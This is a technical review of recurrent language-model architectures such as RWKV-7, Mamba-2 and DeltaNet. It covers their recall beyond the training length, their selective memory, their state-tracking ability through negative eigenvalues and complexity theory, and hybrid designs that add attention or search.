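RWKV's formulas set no limit on the length of a text. But Peng and colleagues trained their RWKV-7 models on windows of 4,096 tokens, so training never corrected how the models used their states beyond that length.

### Beyond the training length

In their pass-key test, Peng and colleagues repeated one sentence many times, hid a key phrase among the copies and asked for it at the end. They then trained both models further on sequences of 128,000 tokens and tested them again:

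| | RWKV-7 1.5B | RWKV-7 2.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, perfect up to | 19,600 tokens | 35,000 tokens |
| After long-text training, reliable up to | 29,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
| After long-text training, degrading around | 40,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |

The smaller model improved with the extra training, but it is unclear whether the larger one did. Before the training, the larger model was perfect up to 35,000 tokens and its accuracy dropped off soon after. Afterwards, it was reliable only up to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy did not drop off until around 50,000.

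Both models also fail at well under half the length they had just trained on. The training data may be part of the reason, because Peng and colleagues packed documents together to fill each sequence. They gave documents of about 128,000 tokens three times the weight of short ones but kept the short ones for variety. When a sequence consists of many unrelated documents, remembering the first does not help predict the last.

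Peng and colleagues measured the loss at each position in long books from PG19, a public collection of old books. RWKV-7 models trained on the Pile kept improving as they read further, and improved more than earlier RWKV versions. Models trained on World, the project's own, much larger dataset, got worse after about 10,000 tokens. Both groups used the same architecture and 4,096-token windows. Peng and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset and models led to overfitting to particular context lengths, and they report that training on long texts fixed the problem. Another difference is that the larger World models began as RWKV-6 models, while the Pile models were trained from scratch.

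### Models that do not learn to forget

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found a sharper version of this failure in Mamba-2, which they first called state collapse and later the inability to forget. Most of the official Mamba-2 models, trained on about 8,000 tokens at a time, found a five-digit pass key with almost perfect accuracy in texts up to that length. In texts longer than 16,000 tokens, their accuracy was poor or zero, even when the pass key was close to the end.

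Steady fading of old content cannot explain that result, because the model would then lose the beginning of a long text but still retain the last few thousand tokens. Chen and colleagues concluded that the state contained the recent content but too much old content was interfering with it.

The product of all the decay factors since the first token gives the fraction of that token's content that a head still keeps. In one layer of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7 per cent after 8,000 tokens, which means an average decay factor of about 0.9999996. Such a head forgets almost nothing, but this does little harm within the training length because 8,000 tokens usually do not overload the state.

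Forcing the model to forget helped, without any further training. One method scaled every decay factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. This reduced the loss on long texts, at some cost on short ones. Another method keeps a second copy of the state that lags r tokens behind and subtracts what is left of it:

    windowed state = S_t − (w_{t−r+1} × ... × w_t) S_{t−r}

Because the update is linear in the state, the subtraction leaves exactly the state that the same writes would have produced if the text had begun r tokens ago.

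Chen and colleagues traced the problem to training texts that are too short for the size of the state. They trained a Mamba-2 on 512-token texts. Early in training it could find pass keys in longer texts, but with more training it got worse at this while getting better within 512 tokens. Remembering everything always helped during training, so the model learned to do that. This fits the difference between the two groups of RWKV-7 models, since the World models had trained on up to 17 times as much text as the Pile models.

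They then looked for the training length at which a model does learn to forget. A model passed if its loss on a text of a million tokens never rose above twice its highest loss within the training length. The threshold grew in a straight line with the state, and the longest text in which a model could reliably find a pass key grew exponentially:

    training length needed  ≈ 5.17 N − 4.47
    longest pass-key text   ≈ 4.76 (1.365^N − 1) − 0.74

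Here N is the state size in millions of numbers, and both lengths are in thousands of tokens. The 370-million-parameter model has 12.9 million numbers in its state, so it needs training texts of about 62,000 tokens. After that training, it found pass keys almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens. The exponential growth is specific to this test, where the filler repeats, so making it longer adds almost no information.

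This much smaller model did far better than RWKV-7 did after its own long-text training. Chen and colleagues discarded every document under 4,000 tokens, which removed 97.6 per cent of their corpus, and carried the state over from one training sequence to the next. They also selected the model versions that did best on pass keys, which inflates the result. Still, the comparison suggests that long training sequences help much more when the documents in them are long too.

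RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 failed less severely than Mamba-2, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the RWKV models' smaller states. On a text made only of line breaks, though, RWKV-6's predictions worsened well before the text reached the model's training length. Chen and colleagues left RWKV-7 out because its update does more than decay. If their line applied to RWKV-7 anyway, the 2.9B model would need training texts of about 23,000 tokens and the 13.3B model about 81,000. The 25,600-token texts used to train the September 2026 versions would then be long enough for the 2.9B model but far too short for the 13.3B model. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on RWKV-7, and its ability to erase single items might lower the threshold.

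Chen and colleagues also saw a few entries of Mamba-2's state explode past the training length while most stayed stable. Lin and colleagues later found hotspots with the same pattern in RWKV-7, at much greater lengths.

Badger (2026) argues in *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* that such limits are a reason to run recurrent models on many short texts at once instead of a few long ones. In a small recurrent model he designed, copying accuracy fell from over 90 to under 30 per cent as the passage grew.

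### Question first, or text first

A model with a limited state could still handle long texts well if it stored only what it would need, so the order of the prompt matters a great deal. In 2023, Peng and colleagues tested RWKV-4 with prompts that other researchers had written for ChatGPT. On one test of language understanding, rewriting the prompt to put the question before the text raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 44.2 to 74.8 per cent. RWKV-4 cannot reweigh past tokens when a question arrives, so it gains more from an early question than a transformer would.

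Repeating the whole prompt, as Arora and colleagues did, has the same effect when the prompt can't be reordered. The gains varied widely between tasks. For a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 23.0 to 42.5 per cent on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, and from 68.7 to 81.6 per cent on extracting facts from regulatory documents. On TriviaQA it rose only from 66.4 to 66.5 per cent, probably because the model already knew many of the answers from training.

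Rereading a prompt takes a recurrent model little time. With 32,768-token prompts, Arora and colleagues' fastest recurrent layer processed each prompt twice in 9.0 milliseconds, while an optimised attention layer took 107.8 milliseconds to process it once.

They also built a model that depends less on order. It first sums the key-value products of the whole prompt, and each prompt token then reads the result, so a token at the start can use information from a question at the end. The next layer can then take the question into account when it computes its keys and values. With 360 million parameters, this model averaged 42.9 per cent on a set of recall-heavy tasks, against 29.2 for the recurrent model it was based on and 43.4 for a transformer. It was trained to read the prompt this way on only the first 1,024 tokens, and at 2,000 tokens the transformer was well ahead.

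A model also needs much less memory to choose what to reread than to use it. In the matrix experiments of Pari and colleagues, a state of about 3,000 numbers was enough to identify which of three stored matrices a later question needed. Applying the matrices accurately took a state about a thousand times larger. Error grew roughly as the sixth power of the number of matrices in single-pass models, and as a power of about 2.3 in models that reread.

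### Why an early question is not always enough

The documents in the rereading tests had at most about 1,000 tokens, far less than these models' states have room for, so the second reading must have changed what the models wrote to their states and not just how much they could hold. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this directly in two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt named a person, listed a phone book, and then asked for that person's number. Ten digits fit easily in any state, but accuracy still fell steadily as the phone book got longer.

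Adding the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. The prompt already contained this information, and the word only put it next to the number.

This happens because a layer's gates depend on its input and not on its state. When the model reads the wanted entry, the entry's vector at first contains only the name and number. Information about which name the prompt asked for is in the lower layers' states, and each layer has to read it out and pass it up before the gates above can respond.

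Yarden and colleagues measured how many layers the model needs to distinguish the wanted entry from the others by training simple classifiers on its internal vectors at each layer. With the word "target", the classifiers succeeded after one or two layers. Without it, they needed nearly ten, and the gates took several more layers to reflect the difference. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already made their updates.

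To test whether the gates were the cause, the researchers copied the gate values for the ten digits from a run with the word into a run without it. Accuracy rose nearly to the level with the word, and copying in the other direction lowered it just as much. Enlarging those ten gates gave almost perfect accuracy, so the mechanism can store the number. But this doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers had to know in advance where the answer was.

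RWKV-7 also computes its decay factors and learning rates from the layer's input, so it could have the same delay. Yarden and colleagues tested only Mamba-2, on one artificial task.

### Cues for what to remember

Park and Yang tested a wider range of models and cues in November 2026. Their prompts list fictional people, each with a name, a phone number, a birthplace and other details, and then ask for one detail about one person. A cue sentence before the list points to what the question will be about. It may give the person's full name, initials or decade of birth, one exact detail, or the kind of detail the question will ask for. Some cues tell the model to ignore a person. Park and Yang measured the difference in recall with and without the cue on the same list and question.

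RWKV-7 was the only pretrained model that responded reliably to the cue. With 16 biographies (about 1,300 tokens), the cue changed recall by only a few percentage points in DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, gated linear attention, RetNet and two hybrid models. These models had plenty of room to improve, since they recalled only 5 to 10 per cent without it.

In RWKV-7, giving the full name raised recall by up to 18 points in the 2.9B model, 42 in the 7.2B and 52 in the 13.3B. The larger models gained most on lists of 64 to 128 people. An exact detail from the person's entry raised recall by up to 30 points, but inexact cues (initials, birth decade and the kind of detail) had no effect.

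The models also failed to use the meaning of the instruction. When the question was about a person A, an instruction to remember A raised the 13.3B model's recall by 46 points. An instruction to ignore A should have lowered recall, but it raised it by 35 points. The most likely mechanism is token matching, in which the cue puts A's name into the state, and when the name reappears in the list, the model stores what follows more strongly, whether the cue said to remember A or ignore A. Park and Yang point out that large transformers also handle negated instructions badly.

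They then fine-tuned the models on 12,000 such lists, all with truthful cues. In a 2.9B RWKV-7, recall with a full-name cue rose from 8 to 97 per cent at 256 biographies, or about 21,000 tokens. Part of this gain is unrelated to the cue, because the training also raised recall without any cue, from 13 to 84 per cent at 64 biographies. Gated DeltaNet is a clearer case of learning from the cue, since its recall stayed at 12 to 17 per cent without one and reached 84 to 93 per cent with one.

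Fine-tuning did less to teach the models what the cues meant. An instruction to ignore A still raised recall of A by 58 points in Gated DeltaNet and 42 in DeltaNet. The effect shrank to 9 points in the 2.9B RWKV-7 and disappeared in the 13.3B. RWKV-7 also began to use initials, which added 20 points for the 2.9B and 36 for the 13.3B. No model learned to use cues that named the kind of detail the question would ask for, although these made up a sixth of the training cues.

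Park and Yang attribute the lack of cue use to pretraining text, which rarely indicates what a later passage will need and usually repeats the exact name when it refers back. They mostly measured recall rather than the state itself, so the fine-tuned models might be using the cue when reading the state as well as when writing to it.

### When models learn to select

Small models trained from scratch show that the architecture can select what to keep. Park and Yang replaced the biographies with random keys and values, so only the cue indicated which records mattered. They trained a four-layer RWKV-7 with 16,384 numbers in its state on lists of up to 1,024 records. On lists of 1,024, it recalled 95 per cent of the cued records and 7.5 per cent of the others. A transformer recalled every record in lists within its training length, with or without a cue.

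The cue helped RWKV-7 less as its state grew. With 128 records, it raised the score by 77 points for a model with 8,192 numbers in its state, by 28 points for one with 16,384, and by almost nothing for one with 65,536, which could hold most of the records without the cue.

Training length mattered too. When its training lists stopped at 512 records, the largest of these models barely learned to use the cue and gained at most 4 points from it. When trained on lists of up to 1,024 records, it gained up to 79. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found about forgetting, since in both cases the models learned to be selective only after training on texts that overfilled their states. If this pattern holds for large models, enlarging the state without lengthening the training texts would make a model worse at choosing what to keep.

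To find where the network holds the cue, Park and Yang copied parts of the state from a run with a cue into a run without one. Copying the first layer's state, taken right after the cue, restored recall of the cued record, while copying the states of the other three layers had no effect. So the first layer holds the cue, and the layers above use it to decide what to store. Gates computed from the input require this two-layer arrangement.

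In a comparison of models with equal state sizes, RWKV-7 learned this in every training run. DeltaNet learned it in two runs out of three, and Gated DeltaNet needed either to start on shorter lists or to get three times as much training. It is still unclear why these similar designs differ so much.

### What a small memory can teach

Having to compress may also be an advantage. Park and Yang gave models handwritten digits as shuffled lists of pixel positions and values, each covering between a quarter and all of the pixels. In training, every question was about a pixel on the list, so a model could answer them all correctly by copying. Park and Yang then asked about pixels that were not on the list.

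The score is the average of the accuracy on ink and the accuracy on background, so always answering "background" gives 0.5. On listed pixels, RWKV-7 scored 0.97 and a transformer of the same size scored 1.00. On missing pixels, RWKV-7 scored 0.86 and the transformer 0.50. The transformer had learned only to copy the pixels it received, while RWKV-7 completed the digit.

RWKV-7 drew on the pixels of the particular digit it was given, not just on what an average digit looks like. When Park and Yang fed it the pixels of a different digit with a similar amount of ink, its score on the original digit fell to 0.64. It also did fairly well on handwritten letters, which were not in its training data, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.74 for a rule that marks ink wherever most digits have it.

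Park and Yang say the digit comparisons rest on one training run per architecture, although their appendix lists three. The large gap on digits would probably appear again in another run, but the lead of 0.06 on letters might not.

Interference between similar keys is a more likely source of the pressure to summarize than the size of the state alone. This model's state has 9,216 numbers, and a digit's 784 black-or-white pixels take at most 784 bits to store. Interference makes exact storage of hundreds of separate pixels harder to learn than a description of the whole shape.

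Experiments on transformers with restricted memory give better evidence that memory limits cause the effect. In a related task, each key's value depended on three hidden numbers, and the model saw 32 of 128 keys. Transformers that could see only part of the list filled in the missing values better than transformers with full memory in all five pairs of training runs and at every window size tested, with a median gain between 0.17 and 0.29. The limit had to be present during training. Imposing it afterwards on a transformer with full memory made its completions worse. When Park and Yang made all the values random, no model completed them better than chance, and the short windows only reduced recall.

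## What can a recurrent state compute that attention cannot?

A model can recall a phone number that is in the text, but some questions have answers that the text never states. Suppose Anna has a red ball, Ben a blue one and Cara a green one. Anna and Ben trade, and then Ben and Cara trade. Cara now has the red ball, although no sentence mentions the two together. To work this out, a reader has to apply each trade to the result of the one before. Researchers call this state tracking, and following the variables of a program or the pieces in a chess game also requires it.

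A fixed-size state has plenty of room for such tasks, and the difficulty is in updating it. Five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, so storing the current one takes about 7 bits, however many trades there are.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) treats state tracking as multiplication in a group, a set of changes that can be combined and undone. Each token is one change, and the model has to work out their combined effect. The simplest case is a light switch that some tokens flip and others leave alone. The order of the flips does not matter, so a model only has to count them and check whether the total is odd, which is the parity problem. Order does matter when people trade balls. If someone with a red ball trades with Ben, and Ben then trades with Cara, Cara ends up with the red ball. If Ben and Cara had traded first, Ben would have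 ended up with it.

The task is easy if the text reports who holds the red ball after each trade, because looking up the last report gives the answer.

### Two classes of parallel computation

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and answer, so it measures how long the computation takes with unlimited processors.

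- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length. A gate can take any number of inputs and check whether at least a certain number of them are 1, which makes counting easy.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the depth may grow with the logarithm of the length. Doubling the input then adds only a constant number of levels.

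Tracking swaps is in NC1, because a parallel scan can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs. David Barrington proved in 1989 that with five objects it is one of the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. With four objects or fewer, the problem reduces to a few rounds of counting, which TC0 circuits can do.

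Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0. A layer mostly adds many numbers, which the counting gates can do at constant depth. Merrill and colleagues extended the result to S4 and models with diagonal updates, such as Mamba. A diagonal model's state contains long products of decay factors, but each channel has its own product of ordinary numbers, which TC0 circuits can compute. RWKV-4, RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 also have diagonal updates, so the same limit applies. Unless TC0 equals NC1, none of these models can track swaps on five objects for sequences of every length.

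The limit concerns texts of unbounded length. A particular transformer may track 50 swaps perfectly, and one with more layers may track 200.

### How one RWKV-7 layer swaps two entries

RWKV-7's update is not diagonal, because its removal term moves content between channels. The proof by Peng and colleagues uses a version of the update with a multiplier c on that term:

    S_t = S_{t−1} (diag(w_t) − c κ̂_t (a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)ᵀ) + v_t k̃_tᵀ

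Suppose one row of the state holds 3, 5 and 7 in three channels, and the model should swap the first two. It can do this with the removal key (1, −1, 0)/√2, with no decay and all rates at 1. Reading the row with this key gives (3 − 5)/√2 = −√2. Subtracting −√2 times the key from the row once gives (4, 4, 7), which removes the difference between the first two channels. Subtracting it twice, with c = 2, reverses the difference and gives (5, 3, 7). Geometrically, the update with c = 2 is a reflection that exchanges the first two axes.

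One layer can then track five objects using five heads with five channels each. At the start of the text, head i stores a 1 in channel i to mark the position of object i. Each token that describes a swap applies the matching reflection in all five heads, so the 1s move with their objects. To check whether every object is back in its original place, head i reads channel i, and the feed-forward layer tests whether all five values are 1. This check alone is among the hardest problems in NC1.

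### Four layers for any regular language

Peng and colleagues also prove that a four-layer RWKV-7 can recognise any regular language, meaning any set of texts that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine that switches between a fixed number of states as it reads. Each token determines the next state for all n of the automaton's states, but one RWKV-7 update can only swap two columns, copy one column over another, or leave everything unchanged. The copy uses the separate learning rates. With rates of (1, 0, 0) in the example, the removal term changes only the first channel, and the row becomes (5, 5, 7).

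The proof gets around this by working in blocks of n tokens:

1. The first two layers work out the current position within a pair of blocks, using reflections that flip a sign or turn a pair of numbers by a fixed angle.
2. The third layer stores the last 2n tokens, and its feed-forward part looks up which swap or copy comes next. Any block of n tokens has a combined effect that n swaps and copies can reproduce.
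3. The fourth layer applies these steps to its state while the model is already reading the next block.

The lookup table needs an entry for every possible sequence of 2n tokens, where n is the number of states in the automaton. With five states and an alphabet of ten tokens, that is about ten billion entries. The number of layers stays at four, but the width of the feed-forward layers can grow with the table, exponentially in n. A classical recurrent network can recognise any regular language with one layer.

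### Does the proof cover the released models?

The constructions for swaps and copies use c = 2, but RWKV-7's language models use c = 1. Peng and colleagues adapt the constructions by halving both c and the decay factors. This halves the whole state at each such update but keeps its entries in the correct proportions, and the normalisation after the read removes the difference in scale. In the example, the row becomes (2.5, 1.5, 3.5), half of (5, 3, 7).

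The released formula does not allow this, because it keeps every decay factor above 0.545 and the conversion needs 0.5. Peng and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas, and the arithmetic is easy to check:

| Update of the row (3, 5, 7) | Result | Rescaled so that the last number is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 2, no decay | 5, 3, 7 | 5, 3, 7 |
| c = 1, no decay | 4, 4, 7 | 4, 4, 7 |
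| c = 1, decay factors of 0.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 3.5 | 5, 3, 7 |
| c = 1, decay factors of 0.545 | 2.64, 1.73, 3.82 | 4.83, 3.17, 7 |

No choice of keys and rates makes a single update exact. The removal key has length 1, so the product of two of its entries is at most ½, and content that moves from one channel to another arrives with at most half its strength. A channel outside the swap keeps at least 54.5 per cent of its strength. The same mismatch rules out an exact copy.

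The error from one swap is small, but it compounds because each swap of the same two channels shrinks their difference to 83 per cent of its proper size. After ten swaps the row should be back at (3, 5, 7), but with rescaling it is (3.84, 4.16, 7).

Two updates in a row can produce an exact swap, which a single update cannot. After the inexact swap, the layer can apply a second update using the removal key (1, 1, 0)/√2 with a rate of 0.166, hardly any decay in the two swapped channels, and a decay factor of 0.834 in all the others. This shrinks everything except the difference between the two channels, and the result is (2.27, 1.36, 3.18), an exact swap with every value scaled to 45 per cent. Text usually takes several tokens to describe a swap, which leaves room for the second update. The released formula can therefore still track five objects in principle, though not with the one update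 per swap that the proof assumes, and trained models may never learn to do this.

The shrinking is a separate problem, because if each swap halves the state, a number that starts at 1 becomes too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent after about 150 swaps. The proof avoids this by letting the precision grow slowly with the length of the text. The normalisation would also stop working much earlier. The paper's pseudocode adds a small constant before dividing, 0.0004 for a model with 40 heads. An output that starts with a spread of 1 has a variance smaller than this constant after six halvings.

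A slightly larger multiplier c would remove the need for the extra update. Any c above 1.09 allows an exact swap at reduced strength with decay factors above the floor, and the theorem that keeps the eigenvalues between −1 and 1 holds for c up to 1.545. Peng and colleagues kept c = 1, which reaches only part of the negative range, because training had been unstable. With c = 2, a decay factor at the floor and a rate near 1 would give an eigenvalue of about −1.455, outside the stable range. They used a variant, RWKV-7a, for a model that plays the board game Othello. This variant decays the state before removing anything, so it can safely use c = 2 and reach the full range from −1 to 1.

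### What models learn in practice

Merrill and colleagues tested trained models on three groups with 60 elements each, so that the groups differed only in structure. The first is addition modulo 60, which works like the minute hand of a clock. The second consists of the arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The third combines the same kind of arrangements of four objects with addition modulo 5. The models had to give the running product after every token, and the researchers recorded how many layers each needed to exceed 90 per cent accuracy.

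A classical recurrent network needed only one layer at every sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences in both groups where order matters. TC0 circuits can handle one of these, the four-object group, so the theoretical limit does not fully explain why these models needed more layers. S4 and Mamba usually needed fewer layers than the transformer.

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with RWKV-7 and a threshold of 95 per cent. RWKV-7 needed fewer layers than the transformer, Mamba and S4, but did slightly worse than the classical network. This fits the theory, although Peng and colleagues do not state which multiplier the test models used.

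Better evidence about the cause comes from Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. They proved that a linear recurrent model cannot solve parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its updates are zero or positive. If it reads a long run of 1s, its state either settles down or grows steadily, while the right answer keeps alternating between odd and even. A multiplier of −1 alternates by itself. They therefore widened the range of eigenvalues in Mamba and DeltaNet from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1, which for DeltaNet only means doubling the erasing rate. They trained the models on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the table, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

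| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Negative eigenvalues are enough for parity, but modular arithmetic also needs updates that mix channels, and Mamba's diagonal update cannot mix them. On swaps of five objects, one DeltaNet layer with the wider eigenvalue range learned the task fully, while five layers with the original range generalized only slightly beyond the training length. Arbitrary rearrangements of five objects were much harder, because one rearrangement can require four swaps, each a reflection, and DeltaNet makes one reflection per token. When Grazzi and colleagues used four tokens for each rearrangement, a five-layer model with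 the wider range worked well on sequences of up to about 50 rearrangements.

The eigenvalues in deployed RWKV-7 can go as low as −0.455, so it meets the condition for parity, but the stored number shrinks by more than half with every flip. However, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) points out that Grazzi and colleagues' condition assumes multiplication without rounding, and constructs a model with no negative eigenvalues that solves parity by exploiting rounding errors.

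### Writing out the intermediate steps

All these limits apply to a model that must answer after a single pass through the text. A transformer can avoid them by writing down the arrangement after each swap, because each step then depends only on the last arrangement and the next swap, which attention can look up easily. Peng and colleagues accept that both transformers and RWKV-7 can carry out any computation if they may write as much as they like. RWKV-7 can also do some of the work in its state, using it as a scratchpad, without generating extra tokens.

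Writing out five positions after each of 1,000 swaps takes a transformer at least 5,000 tokens, and one mistake makes everything after it wrong. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents that each described 1,000 room swaps. Using reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, but five models solved at most one. A transformer that reasons at length can often reach the same answer as a model whose state can track changes, so the practical advantage of such a state is that it needs less computation and is more reliable.

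*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much transformers depend on such intermediate results. The paper turns the swaps into Python sessions in which variables trade values and occasional print statements reveal part of the current state. A pretrained transformer with 0.6 billion parameters learned to follow swaps when prints were frequent, but its accuracy dropped quickly as prints became rarer. It did not learn the task at all with arbitrary rearrangements.

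Siems and colleagues also trained models of 280 million parameters from scratch on sessions of up to 64 commands. DeltaNet with the wider eigenvalue range tracked the variables perfectly and stayed accurate on longer sessions in all five training runs, while the transformer and the ordinary DeltaNet failed. One head in layer 12 did the tracking, almost always with the full reflection. Restricting that head to non-negative eigenvalues ruined the model's accuracy, while restricting any other head made no difference.

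### Does the advantage show up in language?

In the cleanest test on ordinary text, Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the range of eigenvalues. The wider range made general prediction very slightly worse but improved prediction of code and mathematics. On common benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 45.8 per cent with the wider range and 46.1 per cent without it. In February 2026, Siems and colleagues still described the gains on real tasks as modest.

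They suggest that real code is harder because the reader often cannot see what happened. Suppose a program swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. A model then has to track the probability of each outcome and update these probabilities when a later print rules one out. The remaining probabilities have to be scaled up so that they add to one, and the right scale depends on the state. A linear recurrence cannot adjust its scaling to its state, so the stored numbers can shrink exponentially. A network with a non-linear update, like the LSTM, does not have this limitation.

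At a larger scale, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter transformer with a closely matched model that uses Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues in three quarters of its layers. The hybrid did better overall and reached the same MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. But on code, where state tracking ought to help, it scored 17.1 after pretraining against the transformer's 19.6, and it led by less than a point after further training. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues, because the transformer has no recurrent layers. Other large models with recurrent layers, including Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, do not use negative eigenvalues.

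*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) offers the broadest evidence. Its tasks require models to track variables through four kinds of change: setting a value once, overwriting it, adding to it, and swapping it with another variable's value. The models had 275 million parameters and were trained directly on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. Even without negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet handled every kind of change except swaps perfectly at up to 64,000 changes. On swaps, the version with negative eigenvalues worked up to about ten times the training length, while the version without them failed as soon as sequences were longer than in training. Transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths.

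Ordinary pretraining did not produce this ability. On the swap tasks, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with negative eigenvalues and the matching transformer both did no better than guessing among five answers, at any length. The hybrid's layers could in principle represent the solution, but the model did not learn it from web text and code.

Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, did well on the two easier kinds of change, but their accuracy on additions and swaps fell to chance once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. It is less clear how often real text requires this kind of tracking. In a sample of Python functions, many results depended on nearly every step, as in the swap tasks, while many others depended on very few.

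## Does adding attention or a second memory restore recall?

A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps can follow swaps that it could not track in a single pass. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that writing out steps does not repair a recurrent model's recall, but that adding either a search tool or a single layer of softmax attention does.

### Why reasoning step by step does not help

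The proof covers RWKV, Mamba, linear attention and any other model whose state, measured in bits, grows more slowly than the text. Wen and colleagues gave such models four simple tasks: return the token at a given position, return the token that followed a given token, return the token that followed a given run of tokens, and decide whether a token occurs more than a given number of times.

Suppose Alice has a text of n random bits and Bob has a question about it, such as what the 37th bit was. Alice runs the model over the text and sends Bob only the final state. Bob feeds in the question and lets the model reason for any number of steps, but its output depends on the text only through that state. Alice doesn't know the question, so her state must let Bob answer any question about a bit's value. Bob could therefore restart from it once for each position and recover the whole text. By the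 same counting argument as for copying, the state must hold about n bits, however long the model reasons.

A transformer of fixed size solves all four tasks, because its cache keeps the text available at every step.

Some problems require recall even though they don't look like recall tasks. Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a network of points and links is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. Suppose every point is linked to one of two hubs, forming two separate stars, and one last link is added between two points that aren't hubs. If the two points belong to different stars, the link joins everything into a tree. If they belong to the same star, it closes a loop and leaves the other star cut off. A model that reads this link last has to remember which hub each point belongs to, so it needs a state that grows with the network. A transformer can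 write out a walk through the network and look up the next link at each step.

When models can write out intermediate steps, the gap also runs in only one direction, because a transformer can then imitate any fixed-size recurrent model with a modest number of extra parameters and steps. Some recurrent models can do things without written steps that transformers cannot, such as tracking swaps over any length.

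These results concern texts too long for the state. Wen and colleagues stress that a recurrent model can still retrieve from a text whose length is proportional to the size of its state. The state of RWKV-7 2.9B can probably hold roughly 100,000 random tokens, so the theorem does little to explain why a model of that size would fail on a 5,000-token prompt.

### Searching the text

The raw text takes very little room. A token from RWKV's vocabulary fits in two bytes, so 100,000 tokens take 0.2 MB.

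Wen and colleagues therefore let the model write a search pattern between two special markers. An ordinary program searches everything written so far for that pattern and appends the first match, which the model reads like any other text. To recall what followed "Anna", the model writes a pattern that matches "Anna" and captures the next word.

A search tool that only returns the token after a given token is not enough. If every second token in a text is the same filler word, the tool returns that word for almost every query and never finds the 37th token. Regular expressions, a standard language for search patterns, can also count positions. With them, a small recurrent model can solve all the tasks above and carry out any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps. The model keeps its current position in the state, writes each change to its working memory into the text as a labelled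 entry, and searches for an entry when it needs one.

This proof concerns what such a model could represent, and Wen and colleagues point out that no training data existed for searches of this kind. The approach looks more practical now that models routinely learn to call tools, as the newer RWKV models can. But a search only works if the model knows what wording to look for. A pattern can easily find a name like "Anna", but it can't find "the customer who complained about the delay" unless the text uses those words.

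Rereading is a softer kind of search, because the model reads the old tokens into its state again. One model from Pari and colleagues learned without labels what to reread, but it chose among three fixed 21-token patterns that suit only their matrix task. They suggest that a general version might let the model place its own bookmarks in the text.

### Adding one layer of attention

Wen and colleagues' other remedy is to put one transformer layer on top of a recurrent model. The layer stores a key and a value for each token, computed from the recurrent layers' output, and looks up matches using attention. The combined model can solve the four retrieval tasks without writing out intermediate steps, and can solve the tree problem if it writes them out.

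The experiments used networks of 16, 32 and 64 points and models of 0.5 to 2 million parameters. Neither Mamba nor a transformer learned to recognise which networks were trees without writing out steps. Writing out steps improved both, but Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the networks grew. When the models could search, all of them were nearly perfect. A Mamba with one transformer layer on top did about as well as the transformer.

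Wen and colleagues also compared three language models of about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. One was a transformer, and the others were a Mamba model and a hybrid with four attention layers, both trained to imitate the transformer. They kept 350 questions that all three models answered correctly from the two paragraphs alone, then mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs. Mamba lost the most accuracy, and the hybrid lost much less. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, the accuracy of all three models stayed stable, so the length of the prompt alone did not cause the drop.

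### Hybrid models in use

Developers of large hybrids have mostly settled on three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next uses this ratio, with Gated DeltaNet as the recurrent layer and softmax attention as the other. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* describes linear attention as fast but weak at recall, and reports that the mix consistently beat either kind of layer alone. *Kimi Linear* uses the same ratio with Kimi Delta Attention as the recurrent layer.

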